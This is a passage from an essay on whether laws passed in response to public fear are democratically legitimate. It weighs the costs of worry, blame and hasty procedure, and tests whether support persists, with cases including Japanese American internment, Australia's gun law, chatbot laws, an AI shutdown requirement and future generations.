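For example, suppose 50,000 people below a dam each spend ten days a year worrying about it, and surveys put the cost of a day's worry at $5. The worry costs $2.5 million a year. An inspection programme that halved the worry would produce $1.25 million a year in benefits from reduced worry alone. If the programme cost $1 million a year, it would be worth having even if the dam were already safe.

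That answers part of the sceptical argument, because a law can serve people's real interests by calming a baseless fear. Correcting the fear with honest information would be cheaper if it worked, but Sunstein doubts whether it does, which strengthens Adler's case. However, counting fear gives availability entrepreneurs an incentive to create more of it, since every person they frighten adds to the measured benefits of their bill.

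Some fears also deserve less weight because of the values behind them. Kahan discusses patients who worry about catching HIV from an infected surgeon but calmly accept much larger risks from the surgery itself. He suggests that their fear may express disapproval of the people they associate with AIDS. Their distress is real, but it would be unjust to end a surgeon's career to relieve it.

People may also want a law because they blame someone, whether or not they are afraid. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff argued in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* (2006) that standard risk assessment pays too little attention to what causes a hazard. If lightning and careless railway maintenance each killed ten people a year, only the railway company would have done something wrong, and a government that ignored both would be failing to hold the company to account.

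Blame explains the chatbot laws better than fear does. Adam Raine's parents accused a company of harming their son, and a legislator could agree that companies should be held responsible for such harm without knowing how often it happens. But blame is a better reason for letting families sue than for spending a particular amount on prevention. Legislators can also blame the wrong person, especially when they act before investigators have found the cause.

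### How the legislature made the law

Legitimacy depends partly on procedure, and a fair procedure can produce a bad law. Congress may have wasted money when it required automatic braking on railways, but as an elected legislature it had the authority to do so. Conversely, a law that saves many lives can have a serious democratic defect if the people it burdens had no chance to object.

Haste is a problem mainly for that reason. After the Christchurch attack, the New Zealand public had only about two days to comment on the gun ban bill before parliament passed it. David Seymour, who cast the only vote against it, objected to the speed. But gun owners could comment, they could vote at the next election, and the government paid them for the weapons they gave up. A longer hearing would have been better, though it probably wouldn't have changed the result.

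The American treatment of people of Japanese descent in 1942 was much worse. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt authorised the army to remove people from parts of the country, and in March Congress made it a crime to disobey the army's orders. The government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes and held most of them in camps. About two-thirds were American citizens. Many of the others couldn't vote because the law barred immigrants from Japan from becoming citizens.

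In a poll that March, 93% of Americans supported removing Japanese people who weren't citizens, and 59% supported removing Japanese Americans who were. The policy burdened the majority very little, and the government didn't remove German and Italian Americans in the same way. When a frightened majority can put the whole burden on an unpopular minority, the majority's support is weak evidence that the burden is justified. A useful check is whether the majority would accept the law if it applied equally to them.

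### Does support last after the fear fades?

In *The Federalist*, a series of essays defending the American constitution, James Madison warned that people sometimes demand measures they "will afterwards be the most ready to lament and condemn". He thought a senate could resist such demands until the public calmed down. His warning suggests that a law is more democratically legitimate if most people still support it after the fear has faded and they know its drawbacks.

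A pollster could apply this persistence test by asking the same question before the disaster, just after it and several years later. Suppose support for one law rises from 55% to 80% and then falls to 58%, while support for another rises from 35% to 70% and then falls to 36%. Both laws had majority support when they passed, but only the first kept it. Polling also avoids a risk of sunset clauses, which can let a law expire because legislators are too busy to renew it.

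Judged by whether public support outlasted the fear, Australia's 1996 gun law does fairly well. Governments agreed on it when fear and grief over the Port Arthur massacre were at their height. In an Essential poll twenty years later, only about 6% of Australians thought the gun laws were too strong, and nearly half wanted them stronger. Hardly any respondents can still have been reacting to the shock of 1996.

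The 1942 policy of removing and detaining Japanese Americans fails the test of whether a law keeps its support after the fear has passed. In 1988 Congress apologised, authorised $20,000 for each surviving detainee, and blamed racial prejudice, wartime hysteria and a failure of political leadership. Many voters of 1942 had died by then, so the apology partly reflected a new generation's judgement. But some supporters of the policy also changed their minds. Earl Warren, who had pressed for the removals as California's attorney general, later wrote that he deeply regretted it.

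The 1942 case also shows the test's worst weakness, which is that its result comes too late. The detainees needed protection in 1942, and an apology 46 years later couldn't give them back their homes or their time. The test therefore can't replace courts and constitutional rights.

Lasting support can also be misleading, because people tend to get used to whatever law they have and may never hear that it isn't working. Megan's Law has stayed popular although there is little sign that it prevents sexual assaults. It may be democratically legitimate and still be a poor law. But if voters don't know its results, the sceptic can fairly say that their support still isn't informed.

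Falling support for a law that guards against a rare catastrophe is equally hard to interpret. Voters may have learned that the law costs too much, which would be a considered change of mind, or they may have stopped thinking about the danger because nothing has happened for ten years. A pollster could distinguish these explanations by reminding half the respondents of the risk and its estimated probability before asking about the law.

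### Steady majorities and people not yet born

The sceptical argument concerns legislatures that respond too readily to the public, but legislatures can also ignore public opinion for years. Nine in ten American adults already favoured background checks on all gun sales when Congress left them out of the 2022 act. If Congress required them after another massacre, a critic could say that fear determined when Congress acted, but would be wrong to say that it created the majority in favour.

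Opinion before an event is therefore as important as opinion afterwards. Most voters seem to have wanted AI developers to be able to shut down their systems even before news of the Hugging Face breach, so demand for a kill switch probably isn't just a reaction to it. This earlier support isn't strong evidence of informed support, because people can easily favour a shutdown requirement when nobody mentions the cost or explains how it would work.

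Some of the people with most at stake can't answer a poll because they haven't been born. Risk B, the catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, has about a 3.9% chance of happening at least once in the next 40 years and a 9.5% chance in the next 100. So nearly three-fifths of the century's risk of a first catastrophe comes after the first 40 years, when many of today's voters will be dead and many of those in danger will be people not yet born today. If a democracy should consider everyone its decisions affect, it should consider these future people too.

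It is less clear what future generations can claim. Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that major policies change who meets whom and when they have children, and so which people are born. Someone born after a catastrophe might never have existed if the government had acted differently, so it is hard to say that the government made that person worse off. If a catastrophe ended humanity, later generations would never exist, and many philosophers doubt that anyone can wrong people who never exist. These puzzles don't apply to children alive today, who also can't vote and could live through most of the century.

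Wales tried to give future people a representative in 2015, when it passed a law creating a Future Generations Commissioner. The commissioner can advise public bodies, review how well they consider the long term and make recommendations, but can't block their decisions. That limit is sensible, because future people can't dismiss a representative who gets their interests wrong.

Anyone can claim to speak for future generations. A legislator might say they need protection from losing control of AI, and an opponent might say they need the medicines AI could discover. Neither can cite a vote or a poll of them. The interests of future generations are a good reason for a legislature to study a risk that has no victims yet, but voters alive today still have to decide how much to give up to reduce it.
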